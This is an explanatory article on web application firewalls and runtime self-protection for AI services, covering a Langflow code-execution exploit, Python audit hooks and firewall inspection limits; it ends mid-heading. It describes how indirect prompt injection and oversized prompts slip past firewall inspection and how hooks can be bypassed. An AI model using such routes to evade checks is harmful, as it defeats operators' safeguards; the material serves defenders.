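# Web application firewalls and runtime application self-protection for deployed AI services

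## What web application firewalls and runtime self-protection do, and how a request reaches a model

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects HTTP requests before they reach an application and uses rules or scores to decide which to block. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other programs use to reach web services. A WAF is usually a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of a web service, receives every request to the service and passes on the ones it accepts. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) is security code inside a running application that intercepts sensitive operations, such as a database query or the start of a new program, and can stop them before they execute.

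Web application firewalls and runtime self-protection are older than the chatbots, coding assistants and agents that companies now run as web services. Those services still receive HTTP requests and run ordinary code, so both defences apply to them. But some attacks on an AI service are written in plain English, and some bypass the firewall. What either defence can do depends largely on where it sits and what data passes that point.

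### Where the two technologies came from

ModSecurity, a free and widely used WAF, began as one man's side project. In *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)*, Ristic (2010) writes that he started work on it in 2002, moved to full-time development in 2004 and sold his business to Breach Security in 2006. According to the ModSecurity handbook from Feisty Duck, he was responsible for the security of several web products when he started, and he wanted to see whether anyone was attacking them, which standard server logs barely showed. The security company Trustwave bought Breach in 2010 and moved ModSecurity to a more permissive licence in 2011, after which commercial vendors began to build the engine into their own products. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, took over the project in January 2024, according to its *ModSecurity WAF*.

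The engine needs rules to be useful. Its best-known set is the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), which started in 2006 and joined the OWASP foundation in 2009, according to a 2017 OWASP blog post by co-leader Christian Folini. These generic rules describe what attacks tend to look like, not the flaws of any one application.

RASP came a decade later. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Growth of Runtime Application Self Protection* credits the term to Joseph Feiman of the analyst firm Gartner and dates the technology's emergence to 2012. Gartner's *Runtime application self-protection (RASP)* defines it as technology built or linked into an application or its runtime environment that can control execution and detect and prevent attacks in real time. Computer Weekly's *RASP helps apps protect themselves, but is it ready for the enterprise?* reported Feiman's argument that firewalls and other outer defences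 cannot observe what happens inside an application while it runs. It also quoted a sceptic, Gary McGraw of the consulting firm Cigital, who thought the idea sound in principle but said that in practice it had worked only for one or two weak categories of bugs. Performance was also a concern, as Feiman's 2012 report gave vendors' own estimates of 2% to 3% overhead and other evidence of 10% or more.

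In September 2020, NIST, the US standards institute, published the fifth revision of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards written for federal systems and used well beyond them. It contains a control, SI-7(17), that calls for runtime application self-protection (RASP). Security Boulevard (2020) listed this control among the additions since the fourth revision of 2013. The control's text contrasts RASP with perimeter defences, which rely only on network information, and allows RASP to run in either monitor or protection mode.

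### One SQL injection, inspected twice

SQL is the language in which applications query databases, and SQL injection is the textbook attack on a web application. Suppose a shop has a page where customers look up orders by name, and its code builds the query by pasting the name into a template:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '[name]'`

A customer who types Miller gets Miller's orders. An attacker can get everyone's orders by typing a quotation mark, which ends the quoted name in the database query early, followed by a condition that is true of every row. NIST describes the general fault as an application using outside input to construct a structured message without encoding it properly, with the result that the receiving component interprets data as control information.

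ModSecurity parses this request's headers, then its body, and extracts each parameter. Browsers send a quotation mark as a percent sign and two digits, and attackers vary capital letters, spacing and encoding to disguise a pattern, so the CRS rules decode the values and convert them to a common form before looking for signs of an attack. Each rule specifies a part of the request to examine, a test to apply to it and the actions to take on a match.

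In the CRS a match does not block anything by itself. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to a running total according to its severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF compares the total with a threshold:

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, and the WAF denies the request if S ≥ T

Each s is the score of one matching rule, and T is the threshold, which is 5 by default for requests. A request that matches one warning rule scores 3 and passes. If it also matches a notice rule, it scores 5 and the WAF blocks it. The shop's attacker will probably score much higher, because more than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection and a real attack easily collects 15 or 20 points. A rarer attack may match a single critical rule and score exactly 5, which is why the project advises against a higher threshold. Version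 4 of the rules keeps the severity scores and threshold settings of version 3 (OWASP CRS, 2026).

Operators can choose other thresholds. Cloudflare, which runs a commercial WAF, applies the same cumulative method to OWASP rules with thresholds of 25, 40 or 60 and a default of 40. It warns that file uploads may trigger the strictest setting. Operators of new CRS installations often start with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks almost nothing, and lower it in steps as they remove false alarms.

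Two rates describe how well any such detector works: the true-positive rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Detection and false-positive rates usually rise together. The CRS has a setting called the paranoia level, which switches on stricter rules. Folini estimated for OWASP that the default level detects about 80% of attacks with very few false alarms, while higher levels detect 95% or even 99% but raise many more false alarms. These are a project leader's round figures, with no published test to support them. On a site that receives a million harmless requests a day, even a 0.1% false-positive rate stops a thousand of them, quite possibly more than the number of real attacks.

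The RASP agent acts later, after the shop's code has built the query. An agent is monitoring code that the operator loads into the application. It works through hooks, which are points in a program where a monitor takes control before or after a function call. For SQL injection, the natural place for a hook is the database driver, the library the application uses to send queries. When the application calls the driver, the hook runs first and receives the query as the database would get it. The agent also has the original request, so it can locate the customer's input inside the query.

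The agent then commonly checks the query's structure by splitting it into keywords, names, operators and quoted values. In the harmless query, "Miller" lies wholly inside one quoted value, but in the attack the input extends past the end of that value, so part of it becomes SQL. A customer name should never change the query's structure, so the agent raises an error instead of passing the query to the database.

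The difference matters particularly for AI services, where a programmer might paste a broken SQL query into a coding assistant and ask for help. The message looks much like SQL injection, so a WAF that applies its usual rules may well block it. The structural test would not flag it, because the pasted text never becomes part of a query that the application runs. However, the structural test requires the agent to recognise the user's input in the query, and a simple text comparison will miss that input if the application has decoded or rewritten it on the way.

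The proper repair is for the shop to use a parameterised interface, which sends the query template and the customer's name to the database separately, so that the name cannot change the command whatever it contains. NIST lists this as a way of preventing injection altogether. WAFs and RASP agents exist because much running software does not use such interfaces everywhere, and because repairs take time. A WAF or RASP rule that blocks exploitation of a known flaw until someone fixes the software is called a virtual patch.

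### What a chat request passes through

A third kind of monitor works below the application, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, and a kernel-level monitor observes those requests. *Low-level RASP* (Li, Li and Lin, 2023) compares the data available to monitors in these different positions during one attack, in which a malicious request makes a Java application look up an object on an attacker's server. A WAF has only the raw traffic to match against known patterns. A RASP agent has the traffic, the lookup method that the application executed and the network request that followed. A monitor on the host has only that network request, which appears as a connection from the application's process to an outside address. *Low-level RASP* presents its own RASP design, so its preference for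 RASP is unsurprising, but the differences in available data follow from the architecture.

An AI service has more stages than the shop. For example, an employee might ask a company assistant to check whether a customer's order has shipped and to email the customer if it has.

The employee's browser (the client) puts the message into a request body in JSON, a text format with named fields, then encrypts the request and sends it. A reverse proxy at the edge of the company's network decrypts the request, and the WAF runs there. The Feisty Duck handbook notes that ModSecurity does not parse JSON bodies until a rule enables this. WAFs also commonly read only a limited part of a large body, called the inspection window.

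The request then reaches the application, which checks who the employee is and loads the earlier conversation. In the retrieval step, the application searches order records, documents or mailboxes for passages relevant to the question. It then assembles the prompt by joining the developer's instructions, the conversation, the retrieved passages and the new question into one long text, which it sends to the model server. Model servers, such as vLLM and NVIDIA Triton, load a model and answer inference requests. The server divides the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the answer one token at a time.

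The model's first output may be a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding program to run a function. In this example, the first tool call is for a lookup in the order system. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output is a tool call to email the customer. The application sends the email and calls the model a third time to get the final answer, so one message from the employee has led to three model runs and two actions. The application streams the answer to the browser in fragments as the model produces them.

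The comparison below applies to this path and assumes one WAF at the edge, a RASP agent inside the application and a kernel-level monitor on the application's host.

| Stage | WAF at the edge | Agent inside the application | Kernel-level monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Nothing before the request arrives | Nothing | Nothing |
| Edge proxy | Decrypted headers, and the body as far as the inspection window reaches | Nothing yet | Nothing, unless the proxy shares the host |
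| Application | Nothing further | Parsed request, user's identity, function calls and their arguments | Files opened, programs started, connections made |
| Retrieval | Nothing | Search terms and the passages that come back | File reads or a connection to the search index |
| Prompt assembly | Nothing | The whole prompt, and the source of each part if the agent tracks it | Practically nothing: joining text in memory needs no help from the kernel |
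| Model server | Nothing | The prompt going out and the output coming back, but not the server's own code | A connection to the server; its files and processes only if it shares the host |
| Tool call | Nothing, unless the tool's traffic passes the same proxy | Function name and arguments, before the function runs | The resulting file access, new program or connection |
| Streamed answer | Fragments of text, or the whole answer if the proxy holds it back | Text before it leaves the application | Outgoing data, usually without its meaning |

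The WAF handles the employee's question and the final answer, but the retrieved passages, the full prompt and the tool calls don't pass through it. Operators can cover some of this gap by adding inspection points. TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer* describes a newer class of product for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, divides these products into a prompt firewall for user input, a retrieval firewall for data fetched from outside sources and a response firewall for the model's output.

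The agent's column is the fullest, but agents have limits. An agent must support the application's programming language. The early products that Computer Weekly described covered Java and .NET, whereas much AI software is written in Python, which needs its own hooks. Li and colleagues built a shared core to reduce that work, and report that supporting Python took fewer than 200 additional lines of code. If the company rents its model from another firm, it cannot run an agent inside the model server. Even when an agent can read the whole assembled prompt, it has no equivalent of the grammar test that exposed the SQL injection. The original test also does not work when the model writes database queries itself, as some assistants do, because there is no developer's template for the user's input to break out of.

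Streaming makes responses harder to block. ModSecurity blocks reliably because it buffers, holding the complete request before the application gets it and the complete response before the client does. Holding a chat answer until the last token defeats the purpose of streaming, but if the firewall lets fragments through, it may block the answer only after the user has read half of it. Blocking the answer is also too late to stop tool calls. By the time the CRS stops a response, the application has already handled the request and, in the example, sent the email.

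### Three kinds of attack

Ordinary software exploits are the most familiar attacks on AI services. Model servers, web frameworks and tools for building AI workflows have bugs like any other program, and some of those bugs let an outsider run code or read files without having to influence the model. WAF rules, RASP hooks and virtual patches can work here much as they do for the shop, provided that the WAF reads the part of the request that carries the attack and the RASP agent hooks the function that the attack calls.

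Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or a retrieved email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety training or policy forbids. The two overlap, but users usually write jailbreaks themselves to get the forbidden output, whereas an indirect injection turns the assistant against an innocent user. In the table, a direct injection passes through the WAF in the request body, while an indirect one can enter at retrieval, where the WAF can't inspect it.

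Pattern rules written for SQL or scripts have little to match in an ordinary English sentence, and language models have no counterpart to the parameterised interface. Vendors therefore use prompt detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a text contains a prompt injection or a jailbreak. Like the CRS, these detectors produce false positives and false negatives. Christopher Rodriguez of the analyst firm IDC told TechTarget that too many false positives frustrate users, while too many false negatives, the attacks a detector misses, expose the business. Turner thought many current products were reasonably good against jailbreaks and prompt injection, though this is an analyst's impression rather than a test result.

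The remaining attacks target the model's mathematics. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. If a classifier f labels an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) gives a different label. The WAF receives a valid file of normal size, the RASP agent observes a normal call to the model with a normal argument, and the kernel-level monitor records nothing unusual, because all the code runs as intended.

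Other attacks of this kind are visible in the pattern of queries rather than in any single query. Someone who wants to copy a model can send it a great many ordinary questions and train another model on the answers, and someone who wants to hurt its owner financially can send requests that take a lot of computation. A detector that judges one request at a time will find little wrong with any of them. Turner writes in TechTarget that many current LLM firewalls also analyse each prompt separately, so they may miss an attacker who steers a model gradually over a long conversation. Rate limits, an older remedy, can at least address volume, since they count requests per account or address without needing to read them.

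## A code-execution attack on an AI workflow server: Langflow, March 2026

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. In March 2026 attackers began to exploit a flaw that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable Langflow server run code on it with a single HTTP request. This was an ordinary software exploit and involved no prompt injection. It is still harder for a WAF to handle than the SQL injection against the shop, because Langflow's legitimate users also send it code.

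Langflow users build a workflow, called a flow, by dragging components onto a canvas and connecting them. A flow might take a customer's question, search the company's documents and send the question to a model with the passages it found. Each component is a node, and its definition can contain Python code, so users can write whatever the built-in components lack. A Langflow server also tends to hold keys to other services, so an attacker who takes over one server may get into several other systems. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by Sysdig, a security company that recorded the attacks, lists keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, as well as database connections.

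### How request data became running code

The owner of a flow can make it public, for example to offer a chatbot to visitors. Visitors have no account, so Langflow has an endpoint (an address where the server accepts one kind of request) that builds public flows without a login. The flaw, numbered CVE-2026-33017 in a public list of software vulnerabilities, was in this endpoint.

OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces Langflow's security advisory. According to the advisory, if a request to the endpoint included an optional field named `data`, Langflow built the flow that the visitor had supplied, including any Python code in its nodes. Otherwise, it loaded the owner's flow from its database.

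Langflow extracted the code from each node and passed it to `exec()`, a Python function that runs code supplied as data. Langflow used no sandbox, an environment that restricts what code can do, so the visitor's code had all the rights of the server process and could read the server's files, keys and databases. The attack worked even if the flow never started, because Python executes some of a component's statements as soon as Langflow defines the component. The advisory reports success in all six test runs on version 1.7.3, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

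Langflow had a similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-3248, in an endpoint that checks users' code. The developers fixed it by requiring a login. They could not do the same here, because the public endpoint serves people without accounts. The advisory instead recommends removing the `data` field, so that a public flow can run only the definition its owner stored.

An attacker also needed the identifier of a public flow, which shared links reveal. If a server had no public flows, the attacker could create one as long as Langflow's auto-login setting was on, as it was by default. That setting gave any caller an administrator's token (a string that proves a login).

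### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, Sysdig set up decoy servers, or honeypots, running vulnerable copies of Langflow at several cloud providers. The first attempt to attack them came at 16:04 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after publication. Attackers may have reached other servers sooner, so 20 hours is best treated as an upper limit on the delay.

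Over the first 48 hours, Sysdig recorded exploit attempts from six internet addresses. Four sent the same test, which ran a harmless command and reported the result to an outside server. Sysdig attributes these to automated scanning, probably by one operator. The other two addresses used custom scripts. One listed directories, read the system's account file and tried to download another program from a server the attacker had already set up. The other copied the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which on a Langflow server commonly include keys and database passwords. It then searched for configuration files and databases. Both addresses sent data to the same collection server, so the six addresses may represent only two operators. Because the targets were decoys, these attempts show what attackers tried to do but not how many companies lost data.

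Sysdig writes that no public proof of concept existed and that the attackers built working exploits from the advisory's description alone. However, OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified at 20:16 UTC on 17 March, contains a complete working demonstration. Sysdig may have meant only that nobody had published a separate exploit repository, which is how it words the claim elsewhere in the report. If the attackers had a demonstration to copy, their speed is less impressive, but the operators of Langflow servers still had the same amount of time to respond.

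Patching usually takes far longer than 20 hours. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to deploy a patch at about 20 days, and cites Zero Day Clock figures in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Operators also had to check carefully which version was fixed. The advisory lists 1.8.1 as the last affected release, whereas NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, includes 1.8.2 and gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. An operator who relied on the advisory alone could have assumed 1.8.2 was safe.

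CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 March, a week after the first attempt on Sysdig's decoys. The listing required federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw by 8 April, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The deadline fell 22 days after disclosure, so an agency could have met it and still left its server open to attack for three weeks. A virtual patch is meant to protect the server during that period.

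### What a firewall rule should check

A WAF rule that searches request bodies for dangerous Python code would probably block legitimate users if it were strict enough to stop attackers. For example, an analyst might write a component that opens a spreadsheet, adds up a column and sends the total to another service, while an attacker writes one that opens a file of passwords and sends it to another service. Both arrive as JSON containing imports, a file operation and a network call. A list of forbidden words would also be easy to evade, because Python offers many ways to write the same operation.

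A better rule is based on which endpoint receives the code and who is allowed to send it there. Visitors to a public flow don't need to send a flow definition, so a sound virtual patch for CVE-2026-33017 would deny any request to the public build path, `/api/v1/build_public_tmp`, whose JSON body contains the `data` field. Logged-in users build their flows through a different endpoint, so the analyst can keep working. This rule applies the developers' own fix at the proxy, and the WAF doesn't have to analyze any Python code.

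The rule works only if the WAF parses JSON bodies, which operators may have to enable. Searching the raw text for the field's name is less reliable, because the same name can be encoded in more than one way. On this path, the WAF should also reject bodies that it can't parse or that extend past its inspection window, because the forbidden field could be in the part it didn't inspect. A stricter rule would accept only the fields that visitors need. Operators should log matches before blocking them, in case a legitimate client routinely sends the field.

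As an interim fix, Sysdig advised blocking access to the endpoint or switching off public flows, and putting Langflow behind a proxy that requires a login. This is less selective than a body rule, but for a company with no public flows it is simpler and doesn't disable anything the company uses. Neither measure helps if attackers can bypass the proxy and reach Langflow's port directly.

A WAF rule should not rely on authentication alone, because a request can have a valid token and still come from a stranger, as Langflow's auto-login allowed. Attackers later used this weakness. IBM, which publishes security bulletins for Langflow, describes CVE-2026-9198, in which an attacker gets an administrator's token from the auto-login endpoint and then submits code to the validation endpoint, which the developers had put behind a login in 2025. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9198 (GCVE-0-2026-9198)* (2026) lists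 versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected and confirms exploitation on 4 August. The Singapore government's warning, CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), followed two days later. A server whose operator had installed 1.9.0 in the spring was still vulnerable. A WAF rule for the March flaw would not have helped, since the attack used other paths, so operators also need to turn auto-login off or block outside access to it.

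New paths cause the same problem. By the time IBM published another bulletin, on CVE-2026-19286, Langflow had a guard against code execution on its public paths, but a newer path for communication between agents did not call it. CISA had listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). Virtual patches are fast to deploy, and WAF vendors can distribute them to all their customers, as in the React2Shell emergency, but each patch covers only the flaw its author knew about.

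### Stopping the shell from inside Python

An agent inside Langflow can act on what code tries to do, however the code arrived. Python has had built-in support for this since version 3.8. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design proposal for the language, introduced audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls when a program is about to perform certain sensitive operations. Python passes the hook the event's name and arguments, and the hook can log the event, raise an exception to abort the operation, or terminate the process.

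The table below lists the audit events that matter most for Langflow. Their names and arguments come from Python's *Audit events table*, and the last column is a suggested policy for requests to the public build endpoint.

| Operation | Event | What the hook receives | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning source into executable code | `compile` | The source and a file name, where available | Log |
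| Running code through `exec()` | `exec` | The compiled code object | Log |
| Starting a program or shell | `subprocess.Popen`, `os.system`, `os.posix_spawn` | The command, or the program and its arguments | Block |
| Opening a file | `open` | Path, mode and flags | Block for password and key files |
| Connecting to another machine | `socket.connect` | The socket and the address | Block unless the address is on an approved list |

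A hook that blocked every `exec` event would stop the attack, but it would also stop Langflow from loading any component with Python code of its own, because the owner's stored flows go through the same function as the attacker's flow. Blocking every `compile` event would be no better, since Python also raises that event when a program imports an ordinary source file. Dower mentions this problem in his discussion of sandboxes. A running program needs the functions that an attacker would misuse, and there is no general way to decide whether a particular use is safe.

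Starting a shell, a program that runs text commands, is different. According to Sysdig, every attacker in the campaign ran a shell command and then sent its output over the network. A visitor who chats with a public flow should never cause Langflow to start a shell. An agent that blocks this would work as follows:

1. When a request reaches Langflow, a hook in the web framework marks the work that follows with the request's path and user. The agent has to add this mark itself, because audit events don't include it.
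2. Langflow builds the flow and calls `exec()`. The audit hook logs the `compile` and `exec` events and allows both.
3. The attacker's code asks Python to start a shell. Python raises a `subprocess.Popen` event before the new program starts.
4. The hook finds the mark of a public build request, logs the command and raises an exception.
5. Python abandons the call, and the shell never starts.

The agent's mark on a visitor's request has to follow the work into any background job. In the advisory's tests, Langflow answered the request at once with a job number and built the flow in the background a moment later. An agent that removed the mark when the response went out could not trace the shell to a visitor. Some companies may also have public flows that start a program for good reason. Their operators can allow that program by name and still block shells.

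The choice of which events to block also matters. In *PEP 551*, a companion guide that he later withdrew, Dower (2017) described a restricted version of Python that aborts every `os.system` call but only logs programs started through `subprocess.Popen`. He reasoned that production code has little need for `os.system`, whereas `subprocess.Popen` has many legitimate uses. The Langflow attackers used `os.popen`, which Python implements through `subprocess.Popen`, so Dower's example policy would have logged their shells without stopping them. But he also advised administrators to abort operations that they know their own code never uses deliberately, and on that principle an operator could block shells on the public endpoint.

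Hooks of this kind monitor the Python runtime. Some newer RASP agents also hook calls to models and tools, but the Langflow attack did not require such calls.

### What audit hooks cannot guarantee

Dower writes in PEP 578 that audit hooks mainly give defenders a record of what a program does. He says they are not a sandbox, and that earlier attempts to build one inside Python had all failed. Dower and Heimes (2019), the proposal's author and the developer who ruled on it, called the hooks "One piece of a complete security solution" in their conference talk *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*.

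The main difficulty in the Langflow case is that the attacker's code is already running when the hook stops the shell. Python reports the block as an exception, and the attacker's code can catch that exception and try something else. The documentation for *sys*, the Python module that contains the audit functions, therefore recommends that a program leave such an exception unhandled and terminate as quickly as possible. That is safer, but if each blocked request ends the server process, anyone who can send such requests can keep Langflow offline. Running each build in a separate process would limit the damage to that build.

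Some actions useful to an attacker raise no event. The attackers on Sysdig's decoys started a program to print the environment variables, and a hook could have blocked that. But code already running inside Langflow can read the same variables directly, and Python's table has events for changing an environment variable but none for reading one. The next chance to intervene is when the code tries to send the keys out, so outgoing connections need their own rule. Such a rule is practical if the server's flows contact a few known model providers, but much less so if users may connect their flows to any service.

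Another remedy, quoted in SC Media's coverage of the attacks, is to put a honeytoken among Langflow's stored credentials. A honeytoken is a fake credential that raises an alarm when someone uses it. It would not prevent a theft, but it could reveal one that the hooks had missed.

In PEP 551, Dower advises administrators to record each event before aborting the operation and to copy the logs off the machine quickly, since an intruder may try to delete them. He ranks detecting misuse above preventing it, partly because a blocked attacker may switch to a method that is harder to notice. That ranking is debatable for a server full of cloud keys, because an attacker can steal the keys before anybody reads the log. The best compromise is probably to block the few operations that have no legitimate use and log the rest.

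### The same attack from the kernel

Sysdig recommends a different defence, which it also sells. Its products use Falco, a kernel-level monitor. Sysdig matches the Langflow attackers' behaviour to four existing rules, which cover reading sensitive files, looking up domain names associated with attack tools, downloading a script straight into a shell and connecting to known attack servers.

These rules look for behaviour that follows a break-in, so they do not depend on how the attacker got in. Sysdig argues that they would therefore apply on the first day of any new code-execution flaw. This is an advantage over a virtual patch, though the rules for domains and servers presumably still need lists of known bad addresses, and an attacker can rent a new one. Sysdig's report also cites the matches as evidence for the product, but it does not count false alarms or compare the rules with a WAF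 or a RASP agent.

A kernel-level monitor can detect actions that Python's audit hooks miss. If a shell starts and reads a password file, the read happens in a separate process that isn't running Python, so it triggers no audit event. The kernel still handles the file access, so the monitor can detect it. The monitor works the same way for programs in any language, and it is generally harder to disable than a hook in the Langflow process if the attacker controls only that process.

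A kernel-level monitor can record that Langflow started a shell, but not that the shell came from a visitor's request to build a public flow. Dower gave this missing context as one of his reasons for adding audit hooks. Another was that a company may have rules for `curl`, a common download program, that do not apply when Python downloads the same file with its own functions. The Langflow attackers used Python's own functions for the first test messages and `curl` for the second program, so a rule covering only `curl` would have missed the earliest sign of the attack.

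An audit hook also runs before the operation and can prevent it. The detection that Sysdig describes raises an alert about something already happening, and the attacker may have copied the keys by the time someone responds. Other kernel-level tools can block operations, but they lack the context of the request, so their rules have to apply to the whole process. An operator could reasonably forbid the Langflow process to start any shell, but it would be harder to allow a shell for the administrator's scheduled job and forbid one for a visitor.

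### Model servers and unsafe deserialisation

Langflow openly accepted code and ran it. Model servers can have a related flaw in which the code arrives disguised as data. Programs often send each other complex objects, such as a list of pending requests, by serialising them into bytes, which the recipient deserialises to rebuild the object. Python's usual format for this is pickle. Rebuilding a pickled object may involve importing modules and calling functions named in the bytes, so an attacker who controls the bytes can choose harmful functions that run when the recipient loads the data.

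A model too large for one machine must run on several, with worker processes that constantly exchange data. If the workers exchange pickled objects over an internal port that accepts connections from any machine on the network, an intruder who has taken over one machine can send a harmful object to a worker. A WAF at the edge cannot inspect that object because traffic between workers does not pass through it.

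An audit hook inside the worker can intervene while a pickle is loading. Python raises a `pickle.find_class` event whenever the loader looks up a module and a name while rebuilding an object. The hook receives both, so it can compare them with a list of the classes that the workers legitimately exchange and abort the load if they aren't on it. An attack is easier to recognize here than in the Langflow case, because Langflow's users are supposed to send code, whereas Dower notes that code that runs while a pickle is loading is generally malicious.

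The restricted Python in PEP 551 goes further and aborts every such lookup by pickle's standard loader, which would break any worker that exchanges its own classes. A programmer can replace the standard lookup with a safer one that permits only certain classes, but Python then raises no audit event unless the programmer adds it, so an agent that relies on the event misses these loads. A more thorough fix is to exchange data in a format that can't refer to functions and require workers to authenticate each other.

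### Native code, speed and hostile packages

Python's audit events come from the Python runtime and its standard library. AI software also relies heavily on native code, compiled from languages such as C++ for speed, which can ask the operating system to open a file or a connection without going through Python. The hook receives nothing from these operations unless the native code raises its own audit events. Memory errors are a particular concern because an attacker can exploit them without any suspicious Python call. If a model server passes a malformed array of numbers to a faulty native library, the library may overwrite part of the process's memory, and the attacker may gain control. A kernel-level monitor can still detect what the attacker does next.

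An attacker can also use native code to attack the hooks. The Python documentation advises removing or closely monitoring any module that allows arbitrary changes to memory, such as `ctypes`, a standard module for calling native code. This may be impractical on a model server, since numerical libraries may need such access to work.

How much an agent slows the server down is hard to say from the published figures. Dower reports that the audit events made most benchmarks at most about 5% faster or slower, which amounts to no significant change. But he measured Python with no hooks attached, because he regarded the cost of hooks as the choice of whoever adds them. A RASP agent always adds at least one. Python calls the hook for every audit event, including the many that the agent has no interest in, so the added load is roughly

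L = n × t

where n is the number of events per second and t is the time the hook spends on each. With 20,000 events a second and 2 microseconds per event, the hook uses 4% of one processor core. If it takes 20 microseconds because it also examines the chain of function calls behind each event, it uses 40%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest why an agent should discard irrelevant events quickly and examine only a few closely. The cost may matter less on a model server, where most of the time goes into native calculations that raise no events.

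The hardest attacker for a RASP agent to stop is one whose code is part of the application. If someone adds malicious code to a package that a Python program imports, the application loads it with the same rights as its other code and in the same process as the agent. The attack needs no harmful request that a WAF could block. Security tools can carry such code too. Help Net Security reported that the CISA announcement that included Langflow also listed malicious code embedded in Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security.

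According to the Python documentation, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks that a program adds from Python itself. A malicious package that loads before the agent could also block the agent's hook. Existing hooks can block a new one by raising an exception, and if the exception is of a certain type, Python suppresses it, so the agent appears to start normally. An agent can check for this by triggering a harmless event and confirming that its hook receives it, though a determined attacker might anticipate the check.

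For security purposes, the documentation requires at least that the hook be native code and that the operator install it before Python starts. In PEP 551, Dower adds that this first hook should refuse all later ones, so a RASP agent can use a hook only if its hook is the first. He also recommends making the Python installation read-only and verifying signatures on its files, so that nobody can alter a package after it is installed. Signatures don't help if the package was already malicious when its maintainers signed it. For code that an operator can't trust, Dower advises leaving Python unrestricted and running it in an isolated environment, with at least as much separation as a virtual machine provides.

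## How much of a model request a firewall reads: AWS WAF and the React2Shell emergency

A WAF can apply a virtual patch, such as the rule suggested for Langflow, only to the part of a request that it inspects. Ordinary websites mostly receive short forms and search terms, so few of their requests exceed the inspection window. Prompts are often far longer, especially when they include a document or an earlier conversation.

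AWS WAF is a convenient example because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes exact limits on how much of a request the firewall reads. The obvious remedy for a low limit is to raise it. Cloudflare tried this for all its customers in December 2025, in response to a flaw nicknamed React2Shell, and later withdrew the change for its paying customers.

### AWS WAF's inspection windows

Customers attach AWS WAF to another AWS service that receives web traffic, and this host service passes on each request body only up to a size limit. According to AWS's *Considerations for managing body inspection in Amazon WAF*, the limit depends on the host service. Behind an Application Load Balancer, which distributes requests among a company's servers, AWS WAF gets the first 8 KB (8,192 bytes), and customers cannot raise this limit. For CloudFront (Amazon's content delivery network), API Gateway and Bedrock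 AgentCore Gateway, which connects AI agents to tools, the default limit is 16 KB. Customers can raise it in steps of 16 KB up to 64 KB, but AWS charges extra for inspecting bodies over 16 KB.

AWS WAF read at most 8 KB of any request body until April 2023, when AWS introduced the present limits for CloudFront (AWS, 2023). AWS raised the limits for some other services in March 2024, according to its *Document history*.

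Other vendors set different limits. Oracle's WAF inspects at most 8,192 bytes of a request body, and only if the customer turns on body inspection (*HTTP Request Body Inspection for Web Application Firewall*). Cloudflare inspects up to 128 KB for Enterprise customers, less by default for other paying customers, and 1 MB for free customers. Free customers have a higher limit than paying ones because of the React2Shell emergency.

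As a rule of thumb, a token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a window of W bytes holds about W / 4 tokens. A 200,000-token prompt, which many current models accept, takes up about 800 KB.

| Window | Where it applies | Tokens, roughly | Share of a 200,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KB | AWS WAF behind an Application Load Balancer; Oracle's maximum | 2,000 | 1% |
| 16 KB | AWS WAF's default for CloudFront, API Gateway and AgentCore Gateway | 4,000 | 2% |
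| 64 KB | AWS WAF's maximum for the same services | 16,000 | 8% |
| 128 KB | Cloudflare's Enterprise plan | 33,000 | 16% |
| 1 MB | Cloudflare's free plan | 260,000 | All of it |

The real figures are often lower because JSON adds field names and punctuation, and some programs write each accented letter or Chinese character as a six-byte code.

### The newest message comes last

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between calls, so each call has to include the earlier messages. In the company assistant described earlier, the application stores those messages and the browser sends only the new question. In other chat interfaces, the browser resends the whole conversation each time, from oldest message to newest.

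Suppose each question and its answer add 2 KB to the conversation. The nth question then starts (n − 1) × 2 KB in. If the WAF reads only the first 8 KB, the fifth question falls entirely outside that window. With a 16 KB window this happens at the ninth question, and with 64 KB at the thirty-third. From then on, the WAF keeps inspecting old messages it has already inspected and never reads the new one.

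An attacker doesn't need to hold a long conversation first, because the client composes the history it sends and an attacker can make one up. The same problem arises with no history if a user pastes a long document and puts the question underneath.

Keeping the conversation history on the server makes each request shorter and stops a client from inventing earlier assistant answers. It doesn't help with long documents, so the operator still has to decide what the WAF should do with a body it can't read in full.

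### Continue, match or no match

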